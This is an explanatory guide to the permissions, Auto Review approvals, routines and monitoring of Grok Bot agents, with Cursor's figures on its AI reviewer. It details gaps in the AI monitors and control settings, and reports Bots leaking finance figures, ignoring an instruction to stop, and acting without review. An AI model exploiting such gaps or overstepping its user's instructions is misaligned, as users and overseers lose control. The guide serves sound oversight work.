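Letting the model see the card adds a separate risk. Many online purchases require only the card number, expiry date and security code. A model that has read them could type them into a fraudulent shop's website, or copy them into a file that the other Bots can open. The company that supplies the model for a request also receives what the Bot sees. xAI says these companies don't keep the data when Privacy Mode is on, although they may store material that their abuse checks flag.

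### Paying through a wallet

A Bot can also pay through a connected wallet. In November the choices were Link, X Money and Shop Pay. Link belongs to Stripe, which says its wallet for agents helps power Grok Bot's payments. When the agent reaches the checkout, it sends Link a request to spend a specific amount. According to Link, the user approves the amount with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint, and the payment details stay private.

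This lets the user decide on the purchase again, which a saved card does not require. The user sees the amount, and the Bot cannot provide the fingerprint needed to approve it. Link also creates a virtual card number for every purchase and records the transaction. The protection depends on a setting, because Link also lets users approve a budget and leave individual purchases to the agent. With a $500 budget, the agent could buy the $300 printer without asking again, but it should not be able to buy the $3,000 one. Link's wallet for agents is available only to people who created their Link accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore.

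### The user's own desktop and phone

Access to the computer on the user's desk is a separate permission. Through the desktop app, a Bot can run commands on a Mac or Windows machine, read its files and move files between it and the cloud computer. As of 23 November, SpaceXSI offered three settings for each desktop:

- **Ask every time**, the default, shows the exact command and waits for approval.
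- **Always allow** lets commands run without asking.
- **Never allow** blocks them. Both companies recommend this unless a Bot has a specific reason to work on local files.

The first time a Bot tries to run a local command, the chat shows a request to allow "Grok Bot and all Bots" to do so. "Allow once" covers only that command, but "Always allow" changes the setting for every Bot the user has. Someone who chooses "Always allow" so that one Bot can rename a folder of photographs could also give the Slack Bot the same access.

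The Always allow option also weakens the user's earlier decision about what to put on the shared computer, because a Bot can then access a contract the user deliberately kept on the laptop and copy it to the cloud. The Never allow option protects the laptop but doesn't affect what Bots do on the cloud computer.

A team's administrator can set an upper limit. In the documentation of 31 October, the default limit was "Always allow", which left the choice to each member, and a member's stricter setting still applied. Two months earlier, administrators had no dashboard control for this limit. By 23 November, the limit also covered Bots that use apps on a member's phone. Many banks and employers send sign-in requests to phones, so users should be particularly careful about giving a Bot access to theirs.

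xAI distinguishes this permission from Auto Review, which it describes as governing work inside the cloud computer. A user who chooses Always allow should therefore not count on the reviewer to catch a harmful command on their own machine.

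## Setting rules and answering approval requests

An account's permissions limit what a Bot can do. Within that limit, Auto Review determines which actions run immediately and which wait for a person's approval. Users influence the outcome through the wording of their requests, the rules they save and their answers on approval cards.

### How Auto Review decides

Auto Review runs after the Bot has chosen an action and before the action happens. A separate AI model, the reviewer, compares the action with what the user asked for. If the user told the Bot to clear out old spreadsheets, deleting one is more likely to go ahead than if the user only asked for a summary. Only the user's own messages count as requests, not text from an email or a web page, according to SpaceXSI's documentation of 23 November 2026.

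The reviewer can let the action run, send it to the user for approval or deny it. xAI's guide for security teams lists all three outcomes, but its guide for ordinary users lists only the first two. A user may therefore not learn that the reviewer has denied an action unless the Bot mentions it.

The documentation sets these priorities:

- Built-in safety checks always apply, whatever the user's rules say.
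- An Ask first rule always stops a matching action for the user.
- An Allow automatically rule lets a matching action run only if the reviewer finds no other reason to stop it.
- If an action matches both kinds of rule, Ask first wins.

If no rule matches, the decision rests on the built-in checks and the reviewer's judgment.

These priorities determine which check overrides the others, but the documentation doesn't give the order in which Grok Bot runs the checks. The order probably matters little to users, since the result should be the same either way. The makers also don't list the built-in checks, which matters more because users can't tell which dangerous actions Grok Bot would stop without a rule. The warnings on some cards give a rough idea of what the makers consider serious. They cover actions that can't be undone, changes to sign-in or security settings, and sharing data outside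 the chat.

Cursor has published the full order of checks for a feature of the same name in its code editor. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a command on the user's list of approved commands runs immediately. Any other command runs, if possible, in a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the network. Only commands that can't run there go to an AI model. A listed command therefore never reaches the model, whereas Grok Bot's reviewer can still stop an action that matches an "Allow automatically" rule.

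Grok Bot's rules are also written in ordinary language, so a rule about "changing a production dashboard" requires a judgement about whether clicking a particular button counts as a change. SpaceXSI describes Auto Review as model-based, so a model presumably makes that judgement too. An Ask first rule always stops a matching action, provided Grok Bot recognises the match.

### What Auto Review covers

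As of 23 November, xAI said that Auto Review covers:

- **Shell commands**, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system
- **App calls**, the requests a Bot sends to connected apps
- **Computer use**
- **Changes to routines** and to the events that start them
- **Delegation**, when a Bot hands work to another agent, such as one of Cursor's coding agents.

A card about a routine deserves a closer look than a card about a single email, because the change affects every later run.

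The guides differ on which actions Auto Review checks. According to the user guide, it checks each action, but the security guide refers only to "risky" ones. Grok Bot may use a quicker test to pick out the actions that need the model's judgment, as the code editor does, but its makers don't describe one.

Auto Review doesn't cover everything a Bot can change. For example, xAI says it leaves out memory writes and most settings changes. Suppose the owner of the design studio writes, "Don't ask me about small refunds this week," and the Bot saves the instruction without "this week". Auto Review doesn't check the saved note. If the note led the Bot to try to issue a refund a month later, Auto Review could still stop it, but the note would remain and could lead to more refunds.

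Some emails sent from a Bot's own Grok Bot address need the user's approval even if Auto Review would allow them. As of 23 November, an email that the user requested in the chat goes out once Auto Review allows it. An email that the Bot writes during a routine, or in response to an incoming message, stays a draft until the user presses Send. Forwarded emails always need approval, as do emails with attachments that Auto Review can't fully read. SpaceXSI describes these rules only for the Bot's own address, so they may not apply to a connected Gmail account.

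### Answering an approval card

An approval card for an email shows details such as the recipient and the text. On a phone, the user has to tap the card to see the full request. SpaceXSI tells users to check the target, scope and values, and not to approve an action if they can't identify its target or effect. Users can ask the Bot to explain the action in plain language or to produce a draft first.

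A card for a shell command offers Allow and Skip, while a card from an Ask first rule offers Allow and Not now. The table shows the effect of each answer as of 23 November.

| Answer | Effect now | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once, or Allow | The action runs | Grok Bot saves no rule, so a similar action may produce another card |
| Always allow | The action runs | Grok Bot saves an Allow automatically rule, so similar actions can run without a card |
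| Deny | The action doesn't run | The Bot doesn't try it or ask about it again until the user sends another message |
| A new chat message instead of an answer | The card closes and the action doesn't run | The user can ask the Bot to try again |

Typing "yes, go ahead" in the chat closes the card without approving the action, which may surprise people who would answer a colleague that way. The Bot may well take the message as an instruction to try again, but the reviewer then has to assess the action again. Changing the Auto Review settings also closes any open cards. A card from background work eventually expires if nobody answers it.

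Deny blocks an action only temporarily. If the owner denies an email to a client and then asks the Bot about a different job, that message ends the restriction, and the Bot could propose the email again. In SpaceXSI's October documentation, the only stated effect of Deny was to block the action. An owner who wants to decide each time also needs an Ask first rule.

When several people use a Bot, only the person whose request led to an approval card can answer it. This applies in private chats with a Team Bot and in Slack threads. In a group chat, that person is whoever wrote the message the Bot is responding to, and the other members can see who it is. The rule prevents a colleague from approving something by mistake, but it also prevents a manager in the same group chat from approving or denying an employee's card.

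### What Always allow changes

Always allow has the longest-lasting effect of the answers, because it approves one action and also makes Grok Bot save a rule for similar ones. Suppose a Bot asks to email a quote to a client called Ana. Depending on its wording, the new rule might cover quotes to Ana, quotes to any client or every email the Bot sends. The card then displays "Saved to Custom Rules", and the user can read, edit or delete the rule in the settings. Users should ideally read the rule straight away, because Grok Bot may not show a card for later actions that the rule covers.

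In October, personal rules were stored on one desktop, so someone who used a second desktop had to write them again. By 13 November, rules belonged to the account and applied on every desktop and on iPhone, according to xAI's *Settings and notifications*. Rules also aren't specific to one Bot, so if the studio's owner presses Always allow for the bookkeeping Bot, the rule could let the Slack Bot take similar actions.

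An account can have up to 20 Allow automatically rules. At that limit, pressing Always allow replaces the oldest rule, so a quick answer might remove one that the user wrote carefully. Losing a permission is mostly an inconvenience, because it makes Grok Bot more likely to ask. The new rule carries more risk, because the user may have agreed to it without thinking about its scope. SpaceXSI describes no such replacement for Ask first rules, where losing one would remove a point at which Grok Bot stops for approval.

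Choosing "always" also doesn't let every matching action through, because the reviewer can still stop one for another reason and an Ask first rule takes priority. Some cards don't include the "always" option, including those from an Ask first rule and those in group chats. In October, Cursor advised members to choose Allow once for anything involving accounts, money or shared resources.

Users of Cursor's code editor have already objected to an approval that affected more than the action being approved. Boudreaux, in *Run mode not respected*, complained that a box marked "Enable Auto-review" was already ticked on an approval prompt. Running the command with the box ticked changed the user's general setting for approvals. A staff member replied that the box was an intentional nudge towards the new feature, but accepted that pre-ticking it wasn't clear enough. Grok Bot's "Always allow" is a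 separate button with a descriptive label, so it is less likely to surprise people, but it too lets them make a lasting change while they are in the middle of other work.

### Writing a rule

To write a rule in the settings, the user describes one action in plain words and chooses Ask first or Allow automatically. Each rule can have up to 1,000 characters, and the user can have up to 20 rules of each kind. SpaceXSI recommends short, narrow rules that each cover one known action.

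One of SpaceXSI's example rules allows a Bot to run `git status` in a particular folder. This command lists changed files without altering them, so a mistaken approval would do little harm. SpaceXSI warns against rules such as "allow everything in the browser", because websites and tool behavior change. Such a rule would also cover shops, banks and any site the user signs in to later.

Ask first rules involve a different compromise, between limiting the number of cards and reliably catching sensitive messages. After the leak of bank figures that Ancell reported, the studio's owner might write, "Ask first before posting financial information in Slack." This rule would produce few cards, but Grok Bot would have to recognise that "yes, we can afford the printer" reveals something about the studio's finances. "Ask first before posting any message in Slack" is much easier to match and would almost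 certainly have caught that reply, but it would also produce a card for every routine message, even "thanks".

The broader rule is probably better in the first few weeks, when the owner doesn't yet know what the Bot will post. SpaceXSI's support team started similarly, requiring human approval for every action that changed data. The owner could later replace the rule with a narrower one. Adding an "Allow automatically" rule for harmless replies wouldn't help while the broad rule remained, because "Ask first" takes precedence when both match.

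### One campaign budget, requested three ways

SpaceXSI gives an example of a good request about an advertising campaign. The user asks the Bot to reconcile the campaign's data and draft a budget change, and tells it not to alter the campaign or message the agency. The Bot must show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it asks for approval.

Suppose the studio's owner is advertising a spring sale with a daily budget of $200. The owner could set up the job in any of these ways:

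- **A vague request:** "Look at the spring campaign and sort out the budget."
- **A bounded request:** "Compare the spring campaign's spending with its sales and draft a new daily budget. Don't change anything in the campaign or contact the agency. Show me the old figure, the new figure and the effect you expect, then wait."
- **The vague request with a saved rule:** "Ask first before changing the budget of an advertising campaign."

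The table shows what should happen in each case, assuming that Auto Review is on and the owner has no other rules.

| Action the Bot might take | Vague request | Bounded request | Vague request and Ask first rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the spending figures | Probably runs | Probably runs | Probably runs |
| Raise the daily budget to $260 | The reviewer decides, and may consider it requested | The Bot should wait; if it doesn't, the reviewer has a clear reason to stop it | The owner gets a card |
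| Email the agency about the change | The reviewer decides | The Bot shouldn't try; if it does, the reviewer has a clear reason to stop it | The reviewer decides |
| Pause the weakest advertisement | The reviewer decides | The Bot shouldn't try; if it does, the reviewer has a clear reason to stop it | The reviewer decides, unless pausing counts as a budget change |
| Save a note that the owner likes higher budgets | No review | No review | No review |

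The owner's vague request, "Sort out the budget", gives the reviewer little guidance. It could mean changing the budget, so the reviewer could reasonably allow the change.

The rule guarantees an approval card for a budget change if Grok Bot recognises the action, but it doesn't cover any other action. The Bot might email the agency to announce a budget of $260 before trying to change the budget. If the owner denies the change, the budget stays at $200, but the denial can't undo the email, which the agency has already read.

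The bounded request also covers the email and the paused advertisement, and it gives the owner more information to judge by. An approval card triggered by the rule might show only that the Bot is setting a value to 260, while the bounded request also asks for the old figure and the expected effect.

If the owner writes another vague request in the summer, the rule will still apply, but the limits in the spring request may not. For a budget the owner always wants to control, it makes sense to use both.

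### Whether the request is the strongest boundary

In its guide for security teams, xAI calls the boundary in the request "the strongest". xAI doesn't explain why, but there are good reasons to start there. The request affects what the Bot plans to do, so a Bot that follows it never reaches the risky step. The request can also cover things that Auto Review doesn't check, such as what the Bot saves in its memory, and it can be more specific to the job than a general rule.

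A boundary in the request also affects both the Bot's choice of action and the reviewer's judgment of that action, because the reviewer uses the user's messages. If the Bot overlooks "don't contact the agency" halfway through a long task, the reviewer may still detect the conflict.

But both of these steps depend on an AI model interpreting a sentence correctly and acting on it. Telling the Bot "don't contact the agency" doesn't disable the Send button. The Bot's model, which can change between requests, might stop applying the instruction or interpret it as allowing a quick question to the agency.

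The makers treat instructions as weaker when advising companies. Administrators can write Team Rules, such as "never move company data to personal accounts", which every member's Bots should follow. SpaceXAI explained in November that these rules "guide a Bot" and told administrators to use Auto Review rules to control approvals. In September, Cursor more directly recommended Auto Review instructions "for enforcement". It's hard to see why a user's instruction would be the strongest boundary if an administrator's only guides the Bot.

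According to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), the security company NewCore found that users couldn't stop Grok Bot's automatic check-ins by telling a Bot in the chat to stop, although the Bot did ask before writing to an app.

The request can therefore set broader and more precise limits than any other control, but some other controls are harder to break. For example, an account that can only view a campaign prevents a budget change however the models interpret the request. xAI recommends combining Auto Review with controls that "do not depend on a model's judgment", and it counts per-action approvals among them. This is only partly right, because although a person decides how to answer an approval card, a model usually decides whether the card appears, unless a fixed stop applies.

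### Cursor's figures for its code editor

In June 2026, two months before Grok Bot came out, Cursor published figures on the AI reviewer in Auto-review, a feature of its code editor. Agents in the editor write programs and run commands on a developer's own computer. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* how Cursor built and tested the reviewer model, which they call a classifier.

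The team chose a small model for the classifier because each reviewed action has to wait for its decision. Models that did less reasoning weren't always faster. They sometimes spent longer on a difficult case and gave a worse answer. The classifier can also open files before deciding, since a command to run `script.py` might be harmless or destructive depending on what is in the file.

To check that the classifier wouldn't obstruct normal work, the team used about 12 hours of work sessions by Cursor's own developers. Removing duplicates of common actions left 6,122 labelled rows. Dangerous actions were too rare in those sessions to test the classifier properly, so the team also wrote synthetic cases in which an agent might read secret keys, alter a live service's data, follow instructions from an untrusted source or do something with large side effects.

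The team ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear and tightened them. Repeated testing can reduce this inconsistency but may not remove it. Cursor warned editor users that the classifier can wrongly allow or block actions and is "not a security boundary". It advised anyone who needs strict control to approve commands personally.

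In use, the classifier blocked about 4% of the actions it reviewed, and about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. A block doesn't always cause an interruption, because the classifier first sends an explanation to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the job. For example, an agent asked to remove old log files might try to delete the whole folder. After a block, it could delete only those files. The developer gets a prompt only if the agent can't find a safer way.

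This saves people from answering questions that the agent can settle itself. Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing too many, so sending fewer could make each one more useful. But the developer may not learn that the agent tried to delete the folder, which would be useful to know before giving it a larger job.

The two percentages aren't enough to calculate how often agents resolve blocks on their own. If each reviewed action independently has a 4% chance of being blocked, a chat with two reviewed actions has about an 8% chance of at least one block, so interruptions in 7% of chats would mean that nearly every block reached the user. With 20 reviewed actions, that chance rises to about 56%, and the same 7% would mean that agents resolved most blocks themselves. Gomes and McPeak say that agents can continue in most blocked cases, but they don't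 give the number of reviewed actions per chat.

They also compare these results with those of some business customers, who had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The new figure of 4% counts only the actions that reached the classifier, and many commands in the editor run without reaching it. The customers' figure may have been counted differently.

A low rate of interruptions is good for users only if the classifier catches the dangerous actions, since a classifier that approved everything would never interrupt anyone. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of the synthetic dangerous cases the classifier caught, or how often it let a harmful action through in real use.

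These figures don't cover Grok Bot, and neither company appears to have published equivalent figures for it. Grok Bot's reviewer has to judge clicks on websites as well as commands, so its results could be quite different. Gomes and McPeak expected Cursor to apply the same ideas elsewhere, so the two reviewers may have a lot in common. But Grok Bot's documentation doesn't specify whether a Bot receives an explanation when its action is denied and then looks for another way to do the task, as an agent in the editor does.

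### Who can switch Auto Review off

Auto Review is on by default. As of 23 November, anyone with an individual plan could turn it off with one switch in the settings. According to SpaceXSI, a Bot then runs actions without checking them first. Grok Bot keeps the user's rules but doesn't apply them while Auto Review is off, so a user who turns it off to stop one annoying card also disables every personal Ask first rule. Adding a narrow Allow automatically rule is usually better. If an Ask first rule is causing the card, the user can edit that rule instead.

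Companies have more control only on Cursor's Enterprise plan, where an administrator can turn on Enforce Auto-review, a setting that prevents members from switching Auto Review off. The administrator can then add team rules. Members can see these rules but not change them, and any rules they add must be stricter. SpaceXAI suggests Ask first rules for payments, external email, changes to live systems and accepting legal terms. Enforce Auto-review was off by default on 12 November, and an administrator could exempt particular groups from it.

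The word "enforcement" has changed meaning since Grok Bot's early weeks. On 2 September, Cursor described enforcement as "currently active for all users" but also called each member's own setting "the off switch". Enforcement then seems to have meant that Auto Review was working for everyone, though members could still turn it off. By 23 October, SpaceXAI was using the word for the Enterprise lock. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded new labels for Enterprise-only settings on 3 September, but the entry doesn't name this setting, so the meaning could have changed at any time in those seven weeks.

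Auto Review is still on by default for everyone, not only for large companies, and Enterprise administrators now have a lock that the September documentation didn't offer. Smaller companies may have lost the ability to set rules for a whole team, though. In September, Cursor told administrators that they could add team-wide instructions for the reviewer and didn't limit this to one plan. By late October, team Auto Review rules were an Enterprise feature.

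The September instructions could block actions that were "never acceptable", but November's team rules can only make the bot ask first or allow it to act automatically. If a company has an Ask first rule for payments, the employee who requested a payment can still approve it. A company that wants to forbid an action needs a control outside these rules, such as an account without permission to make payments.

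SpaceXAI may also still use the old meaning in places. In November, it introduced its list of what Auto Review checks with the words "With enforcement on". Read literally, this implies that Auto Review checks nothing for the many users who don't have that setting. The user guide contradicts this, so the phrase is probably left over from September.

Two exceptions matter to companies that leave the lock off. First, a team can share Auto Review instructions through Cursor's dashboard, and according to xAI, these apply instead of a member's own rules. An employee who relies on a personal Ask first rule should check the settings page, which shows when this has happened. Second, Team Bots run without Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer an approval card, unless an administrator has turned enforcement on.

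## Leaving a Bot to work unattended or in a group

Someone who has just written to a Bot will probably be around to answer an approval card. When a Bot works overnight, during meetings or at the request of another Bot, the user may not see a card for hours. Whether an unanswered action keeps waiting or lapses depends on what started the work.

### What can start work without a new request

As of 19 November 2026, xAI's *Skills and routines* listed events that could start a routine, including a Slack message, an email to the Bots' own address, an alert from one of several services that software teams use, and a webhook (a web request sent by another program). A Bot can own up to 50 routines, and all of a user's routines together can run up to 300 times an hour, which is too often for a person to check every run.

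An email to the Bots' own address does nothing unless the user sets up a routine to watch for it. The user can limit the routine to certain senders, and by default it runs only if the sender passes standard authentication checks. It can't filter by subject, so a routine that processes a supplier's invoices would also run when the supplier sends a holiday greeting. A Slack routine can respond to a mention, a phrase, the user's own reaction or every message in a channel. xAI advises against responding to every message because the Bot may act on irrelevant ones, and a busy channel can use up a week's allowance in a day.

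Routines may not account for everything a Bot does unprompted. In its launch post, SpaceXAI promised that Bots would become more proactive over time, "picking up work before you need to ask".

Unattended work can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Bot routines refuse to fire*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that routines would not run on Windows, macOS or iOS, even after several resets and a new set of Bots. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was. Grok Bot also doesn't retry a run that fails because of the hourly limits, and in November a known fault was causing some of these failures for users well below their limits. If a user hears nothing overnight, the routine may have found nothing to do or may never have run. It helps to ask for a report after every run, even when there was nothing to do.

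If a user is away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether to keep the routines running, and pause them if nobody replies. xAI presents this as a way to control usage and doesn't specify how long the user must be away, so it is safer for users to pause risky routines themselves before a holiday.

### How long a card waits

As of 23 November, an approval card from a live chat has no time limit. A card from a routine, an incoming message or other background work expires after 30 minutes, and the action doesn't run. In October, SpaceXSI allowed only about 10 minutes. The longer limit helps users who step away briefly, but a card can still expire while the user is asleep.

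Treating silence as a refusal is safer, because otherwise a Bot could take its riskiest actions while nobody was watching. But it can also leave a job half finished. The steps before the approval card stay done, and SpaceXSI doesn't explain whether the Bot goes on to the steps after it. A routine's instructions should therefore cover what the Bot does if nobody answers.

If an expired card offered a rule, the user can still press "Always allow next time". The expired action doesn't run, but Grok Bot saves an Allow automatically rule, so the Bot may take a similar action in the next run without asking. A user who wants the action done now has to ask the Bot to try again. Because that request comes from a live chat, any new card will wait.

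Choosing "Always allow next time" approves actions the user hasn't seen. The approval card for an overnight run shows that night's customer and figures, and the next night's will be different. xAI's *Troubleshooting* suggests choosing Always allow for trusted actions and turning on notifications for Bots that run routines. Notifications keep the decision with the user, but they are of little use while the user is asleep, so important actions are better scheduled for when the user is awake.

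### Which emails wait as drafts

A draft is an unsent message that the user can edit before pressing Send. SpaceXSI gives no time limit for drafts, so a draft that a Bot writes at 2:00 should still be there at 7:00, but a card from 2:00 would have expired.

The rules depend on which email address the Bot uses. In the table, the rules for the Bots' own address come from SpaceXSI's guide of 23 November, and those for drafts in Gmail and Outlook come from xAI's *Message and collaborate*, updated on 12 November.

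| Email | From the Bots' own address | From connected Gmail or Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for it in a chat | Goes out once Auto Review allows it | Waits as a draft by default |
| A routine or incoming message leads to it | Waits as a draft until the user presses Send | Waits as a draft by default |
| It forwards another email | Always waits for the user's approval | No separate rule described |
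| It has an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read | Always waits for the user's approval | No separate rule described |

In Gmail and Outlook, Bots write drafts by default, but a menu on each draft includes "Disable drafts for Bot", which lets that Bot send messages directly if Auto Review allows them. Someone who chooses this to get through a batch of routine replies in the afternoon could also be letting the Bot send email at night. For the Bots' own address, SpaceXSI states that "there's no option for unattended sending" of email from a routine. That makes it the safer address for a routine that writes to customers, even if they would recognise the Gmail address more readily.

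If a file attached to a Gmail or Outlook draft changes after the Bot has prepared the draft, Grok Bot doesn't send the message and shows the draft again. Any Bot on the shared computer can edit files there, so this prevents, for example, a new version of a price list from going out after the user has checked the old one.

Slack messages also wait as drafts by default, so the design studio's Slack Bot should normally show the owner its reply about the printer before posting it, unless the owner has disabled drafts for that Bot.

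### Work passed to other Bots and cloud agents

A Bot can send a job to another Bot, which wakes up, does the work and may reply later. The user can see the handoff in the conversation but can't switch handoffs off. The only control is to tell each Bot to ask first and to remember that instruction. This may not be enough on its own, because NewCore found that a chat instruction didn't stop Grok Bot's automatic check-ins.

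A handoff can also shorten the time the user has to answer. According to SpaceXSI, a card expires after about 30 minutes if the work started with a message from another Bot. Suppose the studio's owner asks the bookkeeping Bot for a quote at 6 p.m. and then goes home. If the bookkeeping Bot asks to email the quote, its card will stay open all evening. If it passes the email to a sales Bot, the sales Bot's card could expire by 7 p.m., even though the owner started the job. It therefore makes sense for the first Bot to do the last step itself when that step is the risky one.

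Bots can also give coding work to Cursor's Cloud Agents, which work on separate computers. As of 12 November, this was on by default, and a team's administrator could turn it off. Auto Review checks the launch of a Cloud Agent, but the agent then works under its own controls, so someone who approves a launch is approving a whole job, which may involve hundreds of commands. A company that limits which websites Grok Bot can reach has to set limits for Cloud Agents separately.

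An X post archived by the newsletter The Code describes an engineer's Bots supervising such agents. Every 30 minutes, the Bots check each pull request (a proposed code change) for security warnings and failed tests. They try to get a stuck agent moving again, and the user can tell them to try 10 times before asking for help. In this one enthusiastic user's account, one-off faults "rarely" need human attention, except when a Bot lacks the permissions to fix them.

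### Who can answer in a group or in Slack

Only the person who made a request can answer its approval card, so work in a Slack thread can stall when that person goes home. A colleague could presumably ask the Bot for the same work and answer the new card. Cards in Slack threads offer Allow once, Deny and a view of the details.

The makers' guides conflict on whether approval requests appear in group chats. On 12 November, xAI wrote that approval requests and drafts "do not appear in a group". On 23 November, SpaceXSI described group cards that show everyone whose answer the Bot is waiting for. The product may have changed in between, or the guides may describe different kinds of group, since one user can put two to six Bots in a group with no other people. Anyone who runs such a group should also check each Bot's own chat for cards.

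In a Slack channel thread, a personal Bot can't pass work to other Bots, but a Team Bot can pass it to the personal Bots of whoever mentioned it. The reply goes back to the same thread. If the studio's owner asks a Team Bot in a channel to check an invoice with the bookkeeping Bot, everyone in the channel can read the answer. A careless question could expose figures much as Shane Mac's Bot did, even if the Team Bot is on its own computer.

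### Team Bots that run without Auto Review

In late November, Team Bots probably still ran without Auto Review in chats where nobody could answer a card, unless an administrator enforced Auto Review. Cursor documented this default on 31 October, and SpaceXAI repeated it on 12 November. The statement was still online on 25 November, and SpaceXSI's guide of 23 November doesn't mention a change.

The makers don't list the chats this affects. A likely example is a Slack channel where a Team Bot runs on a schedule, because there is no requester to answer. If Auto Review isn't running, an Ask first rule presumably can't stop the Bot either.

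The makers may have chosen this default so that Team Bots don't get stuck whenever the reviewer requires human approval. But it removes the check in the chats where nobody is available to notice a mistake. Letting the reviewer refuse risky actions there would make the Bots less useful but a good deal safer.

A company on the Enterprise plan can close the gap by enforcing Auto Review. A smaller team has to limit what the Team Bot can do, for example by giving it a view-only account for the sales database and leaving any changes to a personal Bot, whose owner can answer a card.

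### A nightly sales routine, hour by hour

Suppose the studio's owner sets up a nightly routine for a personal sales Bot. At 1:00, the Bot collects leads (people who might buy something) from the day's enquiries, then updates the sales database, then emails the customers. The owner sleeps from 11:00 to 7:00. Auto Review is on, the owner has written no rules, and the Bot sends email from its own address. The table assumes that the Bot continues with the next step after a card expires.

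| Time | What the Bot does | What the owner finds at 7:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Reads the enquiries and lists 12 leads | Finished |
| 1:20 | Adds the leads to the database, which Auto Review allows | Finished, but nobody has checked the entries |
| 1:40 | Tries to overwrite three existing customers' details, which produces a card | Lapsed at 2:10, so the old details remain |
| 2:10 | Writes 12 emails, one of which offers a returning customer 10% off | Waiting as drafts |
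| 2:30 | Asks the bookkeeping Bot to enter the discount in the accounts, which produces a card | Lapsed at 3:00, so there is no discount |
| 3:00 | Marks all 12 leads as "contacted" | Finished, but wrong, because no email has gone out |

Each approval rule has worked, but the owner still finds problems in the morning. The database lists 12 people as contacted, but none of them has heard from the studio. If the owner sends all the drafts, one customer will receive an offer that isn't in the accounts. If the owner presses "Always allow next time" on the card about customer details, the Bot could overwrite other customers' details the following night without asking.

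Using Gmail with drafts disabled would be worse, because all 12 emails, including the one with the discount, could go out soon after 2:10. If Auto Review stopped one for approval, the approval card would expire half an hour later.

### Moving the decisions to the morning

The makers' starting prompts avoid most of these problems. In xAI's *Use cases*, the sales example asks a Bot to research 25 accounts, draft messages and return a list for review without sending anything. Cursor's *Grok Bot use cases* explains that every starter prompt ends at a review point "on purpose". SpaceXSI's employees differ on how much to let a Bot do without review. In SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for GTM*, a sales employee writes that they trust Grok Bot to do things "end-to-end", while another sales guide, listed in SpaceXSI's *All guides*, describes Bots that "stage work I still send".

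For the studio, staging the work means that the Bot prepares everything at night and changes nothing important until the owner has read it. The owner could rewrite the instruction like this:

> Collect the day's enquiries and add them to a separate list called "Unreviewed leads". List any changes you propose to existing customer records, with the old value, new value and a link to the source. Draft the emails, but offer only discounts that are already in the accounts. Don't edit customer records, send anything or pass work to another Bot. Report what you finished and what failed, even if there were no enquiries.

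The Bot can still add leads overnight because a wrong entry on a separate list is easy to delete and no customer sees it. The rest of the job then happens in the morning:

1. **7:00.** The owner reads the report and compares a few of the leads with the original enquiries.
2. **7:10.** The owner writes to the Bot, "Make changes 1 and 3, and leave 2 as it is." A live message has now started the work, so any card will wait. The reviewer also has a specific request to compare with the Bot's actions.
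3. **7:15.** The owner decides on the discount and has the bookkeeping Bot enter it before adding it to the customer's email.
4. **7:20.** The owner reads each draft and presses Send.
5. **7:30.** The owner asks the Bot to mark as "contacted" only those people whose emails have gone out.

An Ask first rule for changes to customer records would be a useful backup. If the Bot didn't follow its instructions at 1:40 and Grok Bot recognised the change, the card would expire and the old details would stay in place. Cards from Ask first rules don't offer Always allow, so the owner couldn't remove the check by pressing one button in a hurry.

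The new routine takes the owner about half an hour each morning, which is a lot for a small studio. If that is too much, the owner could ask for the five most promising leads instead of all 12, which would be better than approving 12 emails without reading them.

The owner should also try the routine before relying on it. A test run does real work, so it's best to use a made-up enquiry and the owner's own email address. If a routine has no Test button, xAI recommends asking the Bot to do the job once in the chat. That shows whether the Bot can follow the instructions, but any card will wait for an answer. The owner therefore still needs to check the first night's run to see what the Bot does when nobody replies.

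## Watching, stopping and reconstructing a Bot's work

The studio's owner reads the report of an overnight run when it is too late to stop the run. Customers need different tools to watch a Bot work, stop it and find out later what it did, and their plan determines which of these tools they have. The table shows which tools each plan includes as of November 2026. A self-serve team is a company on Cursor's Teams plan, which it can set up by itself.

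| | Individual | Self-serve team | Enterprise customer | Documentation dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing work as it happens | Live view and chats for their own Bots | Members have the same; administrators can't open members' personal Bots | Same as a self-serve team | 12 November |
| Stopping it | Messages, taking control, pausing routines, Reset | Members have the same; administrators can also delete a Bot | Administrators can also end a member's computer or turn Grok Bot off | 12 and 23 November |
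| Finding out afterwards | Chats, files and recent routine runs | Members have the same; administrators see usage totals but no log of actions | Administrators also have audit logs, and Action Recording if they turn it on | 12 and 23 November |

### Watching the screen

To watch a Bot, the user opens its conversation and clicks the preview of the computer in the right-hand panel. According to SpaceXSI, this live view shows clicks, typing, page changes and the Bot's current status. It is most useful just before a step that is hard to undo, such as placing an order, because the user can see the whole page, not just the details on an approval card.

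The live view doesn't show everything a Bot does. A Bot that sends an email through the Gmail app doesn't click anything, so the screen may not change. The conversation shows some of what the live view doesn't. As of 12 November, according to xAI, it displayed the Bot's tool use, computer use, created files and approval requests alongside ordinary messages.

Several Bots are harder to follow than one because each has its own screen, and the user opens the preview from one Bot's conversation at a time. Someone who divides an hour equally among five busy Bots watches each for only 12 minutes, and would probably miss a wrong click, which takes a second. It makes more sense to watch one Bot closely the first time it uses an unfamiliar website, and to rely on approval cards and later checks for the rest of the work.

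In practice, only the person who gave a personal Bot its job can watch it work. An employee's manager can't watch it on any plan, and administrators can see that the Bot exists but can't open it. Enterprise administrators also get a page called Conversation Insights, which, according to SpaceXSI, sorts Bot conversations by type of work and level of automation. Administrators could use it to see that the sales department has started leaving more work to Bots, but not that a Bot is about to email the wrong customer.

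### Stopping a Bot

The quickest way to stop a Bot is to write "Stop now" in its chat. xAI says a direct message from the user takes priority over background work, but the message doesn't undo what the Bot has already done. Closing the app or shutting the laptop doesn't stop the Bot. A monthly spending limit on older Cursor plans doesn't immediately stop a Bot in the middle of a run either, and the Bot can go a little past the limit, according to SpaceXSI.

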